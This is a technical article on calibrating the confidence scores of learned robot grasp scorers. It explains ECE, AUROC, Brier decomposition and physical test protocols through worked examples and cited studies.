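# Calibration of Confidence Scores in Learned Robot Grasping

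## How a grasping robot comes to report a probability

Robotic grasping means taking hold of an object with a mechanical gripper and keeping hold of it while the arm moves. Parcel warehouses depend on it, but it remains hard because a robot rarely has exact data on an object's shape, weight or surface before touching it. Over the past decade, many systems have used a learned model to choose the grip. Engineers train the model on large collections of earlier grasps, real or simulated. The model gives each possible grasp a score between 0 and 1, which people commonly read as the probability that the grasp will succeed. The scores are calibrated if they match the actual success rates, so that 80% of the attempts scored 0.8 succeed.

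### One pick, from image to outcome

Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, built a system whose steps are easy to follow one at a time. A single object lies on a table under a depth camera, which records a distance at every pixel. Software searches the image for pairs of opposite points where two parallel jaws could press towards each other, and it finds several hundred. Each pair fixes a grasp candidate, meaning one proposed gripper pose that the robot could execute: here a position, an angle in the plane of the table, and a depth. (For a suction gripper, a candidate is a point on the surface and a direction of approach.)

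The software then crops the depth image around each candidate grasp and rotates the crop so that the jaws always close along its middle row. A neural network of about 18 million parameters takes the crop and the gripper's depth and outputs one number per candidate. A learned model that does this is called a grasp scorer, and its number is called a confidence score. The robot executes the highest-scoring candidate that the arm can reach without hitting the table. In the physical trials, Mahler and colleagues counted a pick as a success if the gripper still held the object after lifting, carrying and shaking it. Each pick therefore produces a score, such as 0.9, and an outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

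A score of 0.9 allows for one failure in ten, so a single dropped object does not show that the score is wrong. Only the physical success rate, the share of many real attempts that succeed, can show that.

Reporting a probability of success makes sense for a planned grasp when the same plan can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Predicting Grasp Success in the Real World*, a 2019 study with real robots and 3D-printed objects, Rubert, Kappler and colleagues executed the same planned grasp up to five times. On one of their two robots, 126 attempts were of grasps that held every time, 171 were of grasps that failed every time, and 319 were of grasps with mixed results. Mixed grasps are overrepresented in these counts because the researchers stopped after three tries when the results agreed, but they still made up roughly two in five of the planned grasps. No two executions put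 the fingers in exactly the same place, and for many grasps that was enough to change the outcome.

### Where the number comes from

Many grasp scorers are binary classifiers, as the review *Deep Learning Approaches to Grasp Synthesis* (2022) describes. Each training example carries a label, 1 or 0, and the network's output, *q*, is its confidence in the label 1. A common training penalty, cross-entropy, is −log *q* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *q*) when it is 0. If a fraction *p* of the examples that look identical to the network carry the label 1, their average penalty is smallest at *q* = *p*. This is the main reason for reading the output as a probability. It is a probability *of the label*, over the examples in the training set, so its meaning depends on who or what assigned the labels.

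Mahler and colleagues computed the training labels for Dex-Net 2.0 in simulation, generating 6.7 million examples from 1,500 three-dimensional object models without any physical grasps. They labeled a grasp 1 if it was free of collisions and its calculated resistance to disturbing forces, averaged over small random errors in pose and friction, exceeded 0.002. About 21% of the examples met both criteria. The score therefore estimates the probability that a grasp would meet them in simulation, whereas the physical trial tests whether the gripper keeps hold of a real object when shaken. *Dex-Net 3.0* (Mahler, Matl and colleagues, 2017), the follow-up for suction grippers, also uses different criteria in simulation and in physical trials. A simulated grasp is labeled a success if the cup can form a seal with the surface and hold the object against gravity and random disturbances, while a physical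 grasp succeeds if the robot carries the object to a receptacle.

Other scorers learn from physical outcomes. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 robots for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. Their network takes a camera image and a proposed gripper motion, and outputs the probability that the grasp will succeed if the gripper makes that motion and then closes its fingers. The training labels record whether physical grasps succeeded, which is close to the event the network predicts.

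Even a scorer trained on the outcomes of physical picks can report miscalibrated probabilities. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorer trained on about 395,000 picks from working Amazon warehouses. Because failures were rare, the team included extra ones in the training data. Failures made up 15% of the training picks but only 6% of the picks in the main evaluation set. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore tend to overestimate the chance of failure on the evaluation picks. This hardly affects the ranking of candidate picks, which was the scorer's purpose.

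*QT-Opt* (2018) used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on 580,000 physical grasps. The reward is 1 for a successful grasp, minus 0.05 for each time step before the attempt ends, and the network learns the expected total. A grasp that is certain to succeed but still has ten penalised steps to go scores about 0.5, even before any discounting of later rewards. The score is therefore not a probability of success, although it comes from real outcomes and lies between 0 and 1.

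The newest source of such a probability is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. It outputs a short motion, receives a new image, and repeats this until the attempt ends, without needing a list of grasp candidates. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. Many VLA policies divide each dimension of a motion, such as sideways movement or wrist rotation, into discrete values and assign a probability to each value. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the selected values across all dimensions to get a confidence score. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three dimensions give a score of 0.8.

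Training fits these probabilities to the next motion, not directly to task success. If half of the human demonstrations reach round an obstacle from the left and half from the right, the policy may split its probability between the two directions and report a low score, although either route would have worked. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge this gap. They use the average as a proxy for the success of the whole rollout, and have so far tested how well it works only in simulation.

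### Success at what?

A grasp probability is meaningful only once the event it refers to is defined, and papers on grasping define that event in many ways. *Planning Multi-Fingered Grasps as Probabilistic Inference in a Learned Deep Network* (2018) counts a grasp as successful if the robot grasps and lifts the object without dropping it. Rubert and colleagues require a 15 cm lift followed by three seconds without movement in the gripper. *Tactile Regrasp* (2018) predicts whether the object will resist outside disturbances, using touch images taken after the fingers have closed, just before the lift. Predicting the outcome at that stage is easier than predicting it from a camera image before the arm has moved.

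An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A robot makes 100 attempts, and its grasp scorer gives every one of them 0.88.

| Success means | Attempts that succeed | Score minus success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contact made | 96 | −8 points |
| Lifted | 88 | 0 |
| Held through transport | 81 | +7 points |
| Placed where intended | 74 | +14 points |

The robot and the scorer are the same in every row. The scores match the results if success means lifting, but they are overconfident (higher than the success rate of the attempts that receive them) if it means placing. A warehouse that buys the system cares about the last row, but the supplier may well have measured the second.

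Later work at Amazon provides a counterpart to this table from physical picks. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, compared two ways of planning picks over two million picks in test workcells. With the older method, the robot failed to deliver the package in 2.23% of cases, picked up more than one package at once in 0.84%, and found no pick that the arm could carry out in 4.49%. If these categories do not overlap and share a denominator, the failure rate is 2.2%, 3.1% or 7.6%, depending on how many of them count as failures. The learned score in this system predicts only missed deliveries, so a high score does not mean a double pick is unlikely. The newer method cut missed deliveries to 1.80%, while double picks rose slightly, to 0.89%. Li and colleagues suggest that better grips also make it easier to lift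 two packages together.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Rubert and colleagues made 1,349 attempts on their other robot and excluded 243 as invalid, for instance because the hand knocked the object on the way in or the object toppled as the fingers closed. That was sensible for testing measures of grasp quality rather than the whole robot, but an operator would call many of those attempts failures. Counting all 243 as failures would multiply the success rate by 0.82, so 80% would become 66%.

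A firm grasp can still make the task fail. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) separately labels grasps that make the rest of a task infeasible, for example because the gripper blocks the space needed for the next step. For such a grasp, a score for whether the object is held can be high and correct but useless to a robot that has to insert the part somewhere.

### Who records the outcome

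After each attempt, a person or a sensor has to label the result 1 or 0. Rubert and colleagues had a human operator watch every lift, which is practical for a thousand attempts but hardly for a million. Levine and colleagues first relied on gripper width and presumed the robot was holding something if its fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. This often missed thin objects, so they added a drop test, in which the robot photographs the bin, opens its gripper over it and photographs it again. If the two pictures differ, an object has fallen. *QT-Opt* used the same kind of image comparison, and Amazon's test cells used a camera system to detect packages that never reached their destination.

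Suction grippers can also measure vacuum pressure. Air leaking through a gap weakens the suction, so a pressure reading can reveal a lost seal, but it cannot show whether the cup holds one parcel or two stuck together. A weight reading can detect the second parcel but may miss a very light one. Which grasps count as successful therefore depends on the instrument used.

When the sensor makes recording errors, the measured success rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of true successes recorded as successes, and *f* is the share of failures wrongly recorded as successes. In the invented set, 88 of 100 attempts lifted the object. Suppose that the width check misses 8 thin objects among those 88, and that 2 of the 12 failures are recorded as successes because a bent finger keeps the gripper from closing fully. The log then shows 82 successes, and a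 scorer that correctly reports 0.88 looks overconfident by six points. Worse, a scorer trained on these logs would learn 0.82 and pass any test that used the same sensor. Thin objects would also appear in the log as failures however reliably the robot lifted them, even if the two kinds of error cancelled and the overall rate were correct.

Sometimes the log records the outcome of a grasp correctly but the gripper's pose incorrectly. *Robot Learning in Homes* (2018) deals with cheap arms on which worn parts and poor camera calibration put the gripper somewhere other than commanded. The outcome is then recorded for a pose that the robot never reached.

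Correcting for noisy labels can itself distort confidence scores. *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) trains a network once, then trains it again with less weight on attempts whose recorded outcome disagrees with the first prediction, to reduce the influence of faulty measurements and chance. Suppose that some grasps truly succeed 80% of the time and that the first network correctly scores them at 0.8. Under the published formula, their successes get a weight proportional to 0.8 and their failures one proportional to 0.2, so the weighted success rate is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. By this arithmetic, the second round of training pushes a correct score towards overconfidence. The order of the grasps stays the same, so a robot that only picks the best candidate would perform no worse. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* instead either discards uncertain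 examples or gives them soft labels between 0 and 1. Discarding makes the remaining labels less noisy, but they no longer represent all attempts.

### Choosing a grasp and deciding whether to try

To choose among candidate grasps, a robot needs only ranking ability, which is how well its scores place successes above failures. Halving every score would not change which candidate scores highest. It would not affect the controller of Levine and colleagues either, which closes the gripper once the score for closing immediately exceeds 90% of the score for the best available motion, because halving both scores leaves their ratio the same. For the same reason, the 2023 Amazon scorer could work without anyone establishing that a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of success.

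The value of the confidence score must be right once the robot may decline to execute a grasp because confidence is too low (abstention) or pass the attempt to a person (operator handoff). Even the best candidate in a scene may be likely to fail, and the robot has to detect this by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. Mahler and colleagues reported results for a threshold of 0.5 from 50 physical attempts on ten household objects that were not in the network's training data. All 29 grasps that scored above 0.5 succeeded. The success rate over all 50 was 80%, so 11 of the 21 lower-scoring grasps also succeeded. A robot that refused every grasp below 0.5 would have avoided all the failures in that trial, but it would also have called a person 21 times, about half of them for grasps it could have completed by itself.

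## Calibration and ranking ability

The result of that trial is evidence about the order of the scores, but it doesn't establish whether a grasp with a score of 0.5 had an even chance of succeeding. A scorer can get either the order or the probabilities right without getting the other right.

### Three scorers and 100 grasps

Let *S* be the confidence score of an attempt and *Y* its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A scorer is calibrated if

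P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

for every score *s* that it gives. The left-hand side is the success rate among all attempts with the score *s*. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting. Zollo and Zemel use the same definition for VLA policies, with *Y* standing for the success of a whole rollout.

In a hypothetical set of 100 grasps, 50 are easy and succeed 90% of the time, and 50 are hard and succeed 50% of the time. That makes 45 + 25 = 70 successes, a base rate of 70%. Scorer A gives every grasp 0.7. Scorer B gives the easy grasps 0.99 and the hard ones 0.90. Scorer C gives them their true success rates, 0.9 and 0.5.

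A and C are both calibrated. A gives every grasp a score of 0.7, and 70% of the grasps succeed, which is enough to meet the definition. B is overconfident about both kinds of grasp, and badly so about the hard ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. Sort the attempts into groups with similar scores. For group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all attempts, *s*ₖ its average score and *q*ₖ its success rate. Then

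ECE = Σₖ *w*ₖ |*s*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

For B this is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.245, so its scores differ from the success rates by 24.5 percentage points on average.

Ranking ability needs a different measure. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random success has a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting half. Writing *S*⁺ for the score of the success and *S*⁻ for that of the failure,

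AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

The 70 successes and 30 failures form 2,100 pairs. Under B or C, the success has the higher score in the 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs that match an easy success with a hard failure. The two scores tie in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850 pairs, and the failure has the higher score in the remaining 125. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 = 0.738. Under A every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

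| Scorer | Easy grasps | Hard grasps | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.245 | 0.738 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.738 |

A is calibrated and cannot rank; B ranks as well as C and is not calibrated. So neither property implies the other.

C reports the true success rates, but its AUROC is only 0.738 because the five easy grasps that will fail can't be identified in advance in this example. A modest AUROC can result from a weak scorer or from grasps whose outcome varies between executions, as it did for many of the grasps that Rubert and colleagues repeated on their robots.

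AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing change to them leaves it the same. Raising C's scores from 0.5 to 0.90 and from 0.9 to 0.99 turns C into B, which increases ECE from 0 to 0.245 but leaves AUROC at 0.738. A change that isn't strictly increasing can change AUROC. For example, capping all scores at 0.9 would merge B's two values into one and lower its AUROC to 0.5. Calibration can also improve with hardly any change in ranking. On a simulated dataset, *ActiveGrasp* (Lei, Jiang and Daniilidis, 2025) cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, while average precision, another ranking measure, went from 83.3 to 83.1.

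### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows which scores are too high or too low. Each group of attempts becomes a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated scorer lie on the diagonal. A's diagram is a single point at (0.7, 0.7). B's has two points, at (0.99, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.50), and both lie below the diagonal, so B is overconfident. The ECE is the sum of the vertical gaps between the points and the diagonal, each weighted by that point's share of the attempts. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrate* that most diagrams draw every point the same size, so two diagrams can look identical even when their calibration errors differ widely. A histogram of the scores underneath fixes this by showing how many attempts each point represents.

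The format goes back to a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Silva Filho and colleagues plot his figures. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. An early example in grasping is *Improved GQ-CNN* (2018), which contains such curves for the type of network behind Dex-Net 2.0, tested against simulated labels. Without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), calibration was very poor. *Improved GQ-CNN* argues that this leads to bad grasps, because the planner uses the scores to steer a repeated search for better candidates. That follows only if the miscalibration changes how the candidates are ranked. If each round of the search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, B and C would steer it identically.

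The word "overconfident" can mislead when applied to grasp scores. Silva Filho and colleagues use it for a classifier whose scores are too extreme at both ends, so a score of 0.1 for grasps that succeed 30% of the time would count as a symptom. When a robot is deciding whether to try a grasp, this error makes the grasp look worse than it is, while a score that is too high makes it look better.

Standard software can hide calibration errors in the grasps a robot is most likely to execute. Much of the work on classifiers uses a weaker notion, confidence calibration, which checks only the probability of the likelier class. A grasp with a success score of 0.1 then counts as a 90% confident prediction of failure and is grouped with grasps that score 0.9. Suppose half of a scorer's grasps get 0.1 and never succeed, while the other half get 0.9 and succeed 80% of the time. Pooled, the predictions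 are 90% confident and 90% correct, so the reported error is zero. But the robot will mostly execute the grasps that scored 0.9, and those scores are too high by 0.1.

Real scorers rarely give the same score twice, so the analyst has to group the scores, usually by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. Suppose scorer D ranks grasps backwards, giving the easy ones 0.65 and the hard ones 0.75. With five bins, both scores fall between 0.6 and 0.8, where the average score is 0.70 and the success rate is 70%, so ECE is 0. With ten bins, the scores fall in separate bins, each score is 25 percentage points away from its bin's success rate, and ECE is 0.25. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, warn that the choice of bins allows an analyst to fudge results, on purpose or by accident. Making the bins ever narrower doesn't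 solve this, because with few attempts in each bin, chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated scorer an ECE above zero.

Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, proposes a plot that needs no bins. It shows the running total of outcome minus score, divided by the number of attempts, with the attempts sorted from lowest to highest score. The line stays roughly level where the scores are right and slopes where they are wrong. For B it drops to −0.20 over the hard grasps, which come first because their scores are lower, and then more gently to −0.245. For D it climbs to +0.125 and returns to zero. D's average score therefore equals the base rate, and comparing only those two numbers would miss its errors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that such crude measures can look perfect when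 opposite errors cancel.

### What goes into a Brier score

ECE works on groups. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) compare every score *s*ᵢ with its own outcome *y*ᵢ, averaged over *N* attempts:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *s*ᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL). NLL is the cross-entropy loss that many grasp scorers minimise in training. Some authors, including Xenopoulos and colleagues, sum the Brier score over both outcomes, success and failure, which doubles it, so their figures may need halving before they are compared with those from other papers.

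NLL penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. On the 50 easy grasps, B gives 0.99 where C gives 0.90. This raises the Brier score for those grasps only slightly, from 0.090 to 0.098, but it raises NLL from 0.33 to 0.47 because the loss on each of the five failures is now −ln 0.01, or 4.6. A single failure at a score of exactly 1 makes NLL infinite but adds only 1/*N* to the Brier score, the most that any one grasp can add.

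Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only reporting the true probability gives the best expected result. For the Brier score, if a grasp succeeds with probability *p* and gets the confidence score *s*, the expected squared error is (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *s* = *p*.

Applied to groups, the same identity splits the Brier score into parts. If all grasps in group *k* share the score *s*ₖ, their average squared error is (*s*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ), where the second term is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. With *b* for the base rate, the variance of all outcomes together is *b*(1 − *b*), and it equals the variance inside the groups plus the variance between them. Substituting one into the other gives

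Brier = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σₖ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability penalizes miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution rewards sorting grasps into groups with different success rates. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows, with step-by-step algebra, that resolution equals the variance the scores would have after recalibration. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no scorer can change it.

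| Scorer | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.254 | 0.837 |
| C | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| D | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.233 | 0.665 |

B has the same resolution as C and does worse only because it is miscalibrated. A lookup table that replaces 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.90 with 0.5 would fix this. No lookup table would help A, because A gives every grasp the same score.

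D also has the same resolution, although its ranking is reversed and its AUROC is 0.262. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between grasps with different scores, regardless of which group has the higher score. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) relates "uncertainty minus resolution" to AUROC. The two usually change together, but D shows that they are not equivalent.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that other proper scores split in the same way. For NLL, the uncertainty term is 0.611, the resolution of B and C is 0.102, and B's penalty for miscalibration is 0.328. The split is exact only when all grasps in a bin have the same score. If the grasps that B scored 0.99 and 0.90 shared a bin, the three Brier terms would add up to 0.270 instead of 0.254.

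The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different test sets hard to compare. Only 6% of the picks in Amazon's 2023 evaluation set failed. A constant score of 0.94 would have had a Brier score of 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056 on that set, a third of C's Brier score on the 100 invented grasps, even though C's scores match the true success rates.

### Why a constant score can win on ECE

A has a perfect ECE for a general reason. Replacing every score with the average score cannot raise ECE, because the only error left is the gap between the average score and the average outcome, where overestimates and underestimates cancel. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that this holds for all calibration measures known before the one it introduces, whatever the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster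 who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which cardinal is more likely to be chosen.

On a finite sample, the constant can get a lower ECE than the true success rates. Suppose that, by chance, 43 of the easy grasps succeed instead of 45, and 27 of the hard ones instead of 25. A, the constant, still has an ECE of 0, while C, which outputs the true success rates, has an ECE of 0.04. C still has the better Brier score, at 0.186 compared with 0.210 for A.

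Hartline and colleagues give a more extreme example. Each event has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and a forecaster reports every one exactly. No two forecasts coincide, so each forms a group of one with a success rate of 0 or 1, and ECE without bins is at least 1/3. The ECE of a constant 0.5 forecast, however, shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on simulated VLA rollouts. A constant forecast had a lower ECE than their own method (0.017 against 0.062), even though its AUROC was 0.500 and theirs was 0.876.

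Their replacement measure cuts the range of scores in two at a random point. It adds up the score minus the outcome on each side, squares both sums, and averages over all possible cuts. Honest reporting minimises its expected value. On the 100 grasps, though, A and C would tie in expectation (both get 0.0017 after division by *N*²). The measure doesn't reward vagueness, but it still doesn't reward C for telling easy grasps from hard ones, which no measure of calibration alone should be expected to do.

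*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) draws the stricter conclusion that calibration metrics should be used only to decide whether a system needs recalibration, and that proper scoring rules should be used to compare systems. This is a convincing argument against ranking systems by ECE, but the total of a proper score can also mislead. A and D both beat B on the Brier score, even though D ranks the grasps in the wrong order. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), which credits the three-way split of the score to Murphy (1973), offers the rule that a useful forecast's resolution must exceed its reliability penalty, a test that B also fails.

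Whether B is worse than A depends on how the confidence scores will be used. A robot that has to use them unadjusted is safer with A, since B would send it into hard grasps at a stated 90%. An engineer with a few hundred recorded outcomes should prefer B, because they can use them to recalibrate B into C. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* suggests reporting how much of a system's overall score recalibration would remove, which for B is 0.084 out of 0.254, or a third. Reporting this amount alongside the total lets both users compare the systems.

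### Ranking within a scene and across scenes

An AUROC also depends on which grasps are compared. A robot chooses a grasp by ranking the candidates within one scene, but its decision to act depends on how the chosen grasps rank across many scenes. A scorer can rank the candidates well within each scene but rank the chosen grasps poorly across scenes, or the reverse.

Suppose each of the 100 grasps was the better of two candidates in its scene. In the 50 easy scenes, the candidates succeed 90% and 60% of the time, and in the 50 hard scenes, they succeed 50% and 20% of the time. A relative scorer gives the better candidate 0.8 and the worse one 0.4 in every scene. Another scores only the scene, giving both candidates the average of their success rates.

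| | Easy scene, better | Easy scene, worse | Hard scene, better | Hard scene, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Relative scorer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Scene scorer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With the relative scorer, the robot always picks the better candidate, and 70 of 100 picks succeed. With the scene scorer, it has to pick at random, and only 55 succeed, so the relative scorer is clearly better for choosing a grasp. But all the grasps chosen with the relative scorer score 0.8, so its AUROC across scenes is 0.5, while the scene scorer's is 0.70, and the scene scorer is also calibrated. This matters if the robot can hand half of the scenes to a person. With the relative scorer, it can't tell which half to hand over, so 70% of the remaining picks succeed. With the scene scorer, it keeps the easy half, and 75% succeed, even though it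 still chooses between the candidates at random.

*GraRe* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses relative scores to improve the ranking of candidates from an existing grasp detector. Its network predicts a quality for each candidate, and the final score is a weighted mix of that prediction and the detector's own confidence. Because the two numbers have different scales, the method first normalises each within the scene by subtracting the scene's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Three candidates with predicted qualities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 in one scene therefore get the same normalised values (1.22, 0 and −1.22) as three with 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 in another.

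This does no harm when reordering candidates, and the gains are large for weak detectors. Average precision rose from 35.9 to 49.4 for the weakest of five detectors and from 58.1 to 60.0 for the strongest. These tests used real depth images, with labels that were computed rather than obtained from physical attempts. In most images, the detectors had already proposed at least one successful candidate but had not ranked it first. These results don't show when a robot should stop, and a fixed threshold on the final score would be close to meaningless.

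In *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, Sarowar and Kim (2026) report both kinds of ranking for the same systems. They pair 15,800 real colour-and-depth images with 16 grasp candidates each, and a physics simulator determines which grasps succeed. One system, a planner, estimates the object's pose (its position and orientation) with the FoundationPose model. It then tries each candidate in simulation as if that estimate were exact, and scores the grasp by the share of tries that succeed. Another system is an ensemble of five neural networks that score grasps directly from the image.

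| System (simulated outcomes) | AUROC within a scene | Success, all scenes | Success, most confident quarter of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, one pose | 0.935 | 79.1% | 90.2% |
| Network ensemble | 0.891 | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| Planner, 16 sampled poses | 0.987 | 85.9% | 98.8% |

The one-pose planner orders candidates better than the ensemble and picks better grasps overall, but the ensemble is ahead when each system acts only on its most confident quarter of scenes. Its lead is about 23 grasps in 645, and is less certain than it would be with independent images, because many are neighbouring frames from the same video. The planner probably falls behind because its score ignores errors in the estimated pose. Such an error affects every candidate in a scene, which probably disrupts their order less than it disrupts comparisons between scenes. The planner's scores are also coarse, since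 four simulated tries per grasp allow only five values. However, increasing the tries to 64 raised its result on the most confident quarter to only 91.9%, while spreading the same 64 tries over 16 plausible poses raised it to 98.8%.

The within-scene average AUROC excludes 318 of the 2,579 test scenes, because AUROC is defined only when a scene's candidates include at least one success and one failure. In nearly all of the excluded scenes, no candidate succeeds, so the robot should decline to grasp. A benchmark that reports only within-scene ranking therefore omits these cases.

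Work on physical robots had reported ranking across scenes much earlier. In *Dex-Net 3.0* (2017), Mahler and colleagues took one chosen suction grasp per test case and varied the score threshold for attempting it. They recorded the share of cases in which the robot would act (its coverage) and the success rate of the grasps it would attempt. On basic and typical objects, their network had the highest average precision of the methods compared, which they took as a sign that its score could be used to predict failures. This is evidence that the score ranks grasps across scenes, but it does not show that a threshold of 0.8, for example, corresponds to an 80% success rate.

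### Calibrated on average, wrong by object

C has looked faultless up to now. But suppose that half of the 100 grasps were on cardboard boxes and half on transparent bottles, with these results:

| Score | Boxes | Bottles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 (68%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Either | 42 of 50 (84%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

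The right-hand column is the same as before, so C still has an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.170 and an AUROC of 0.738. But its scores are too low for boxes and too high for bottles, with an ECE of 0.14 within each type of object. These errors cancel inside each group of equal scores, so no choice of bins can reveal them. Partly for this reason, Xenopoulos and colleagues built software that lets an analyst select a subgroup and redraw the reliability diagram for that subgroup alone.

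Calibration on average is arguably enough if the robot keeps encountering boxes and bottles in equal numbers and dropping a bottle is no worse than dropping a box. Nine in ten of the grasps with a score of 0.9 will then succeed, so a manager can plan for one failure in ten among them, and nobody who sees only the score could plan better.

Those conditions can easily stop holding. On a shift with only bottles, grasps scored 0.9 fail 20% of the time instead of the implied 10%, and the overall success rate is 56% although the scores average 0.70. Even when the mix is unchanged, all the unexpected failures occur on the glass. If a box and a bottle in the same bin both score 0.9, C ranks them equally even though the box grasps never failed, so the calibration error becomes a ranking error.

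This is why correcting the scores separately for each object type can improve AUROC, while a strictly increasing change of the scores cannot. If each of the four cells is given its own success rate as a score (1.00, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.32), AUROC rises from 0.738 to 0.821 and the Brier score falls from 0.170 to 0.149. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the same 100 outcomes were used to set the new scores and to test them. But the direction of both changes is right, because object type carries information that C's score omits.

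Deciding how finely to divide the objects is harder. A fair test can define groups using only information available before the robot moves, because every scorer is miscalibrated for some group defined by outcome, such as the grasps that failed. Even then, calibration within every group that a camera could distinguish would require the scorer to give the true success probability of each grasp, and no feasible number of attempts could check that. A practical choice is to test the few groups whose share of the work is likely to change or whose failures are more serious. Even this takes many attempts, because splitting 100 grasps evenly by two object types and two scores leaves only 25 in each cell, where a true success rate of 80% will often be measured as 72% or 88%.

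## Checking reported probabilities against physical grasps

To check confidence scores on a real robot, a team logs the score before each grasp, records the outcome, and compares the two over many attempts. The arithmetic is easy, but getting enough attempts of the right kind is harder, partly because someone often has to put the object back each time.

### Setting up the test

The team first writes down what counts as success, which should be the event that the robot's users care about. *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) requires the gripper to close on the target object, lift it from the table, and hold it for a short period without dropping it or letting it slip. Giving that period in seconds would let another team repeat the test more exactly. Many papers give less detail. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticizes the common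 practice of reporting a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the success criteria.

Next, the team freezes the scorer and the rule that picks a grasp from the candidates, as well as the analysis, including the score ranges it will use. Otherwise the team could adjust any of them until the result looked good. In their 2017 trials, Mahler and colleagues used eight 3D-printed objects to set every method's parameters before testing on ten household objects. Sarowar and Kim, who simulated their grasps, fixed their primary comparisons before evaluating the test scenes and presented all the others as supporting analyses.

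The test objects and scenes should represent the work in which the team wants to trust the score. If that work includes new objects, the test objects must be new to the scorer. *Improved GQ-CNN* (2018) reports good calibration curves on simulated labels, but its dataset was split by image, so pictures of the same object could appear in both the training and the validation data. The curves are therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar objects. Each object's pose should also be random. To randomize it, Mahler and colleagues had an operator shake the object in a box and turn the box upside down on the table.

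During the trials, software records each score, along with the object, scene, robot and time, before the arm moves. Whoever labels the outcome shouldn't see the score, because it could bias the label. In the Dex-Net 2.0 trials, the operators didn't know which planner was running, which guards against the same kind of bias.

The log should also record trials in which the robot found no grasp to try. In the simulated tests of ActiveGrasp, Lei and colleagues ran 400 trials, of which 316 succeeded and 41 produced no usable grasp. The success rate is 79% over all trials but 88% over the 359 grasps that the robot executed. Calibration concerns only those 359, since the other trials have no executed grasp to compare with a score. Users also need the rate over all trials, so *GraspBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark, counts missing outputs as failures in its success rates.

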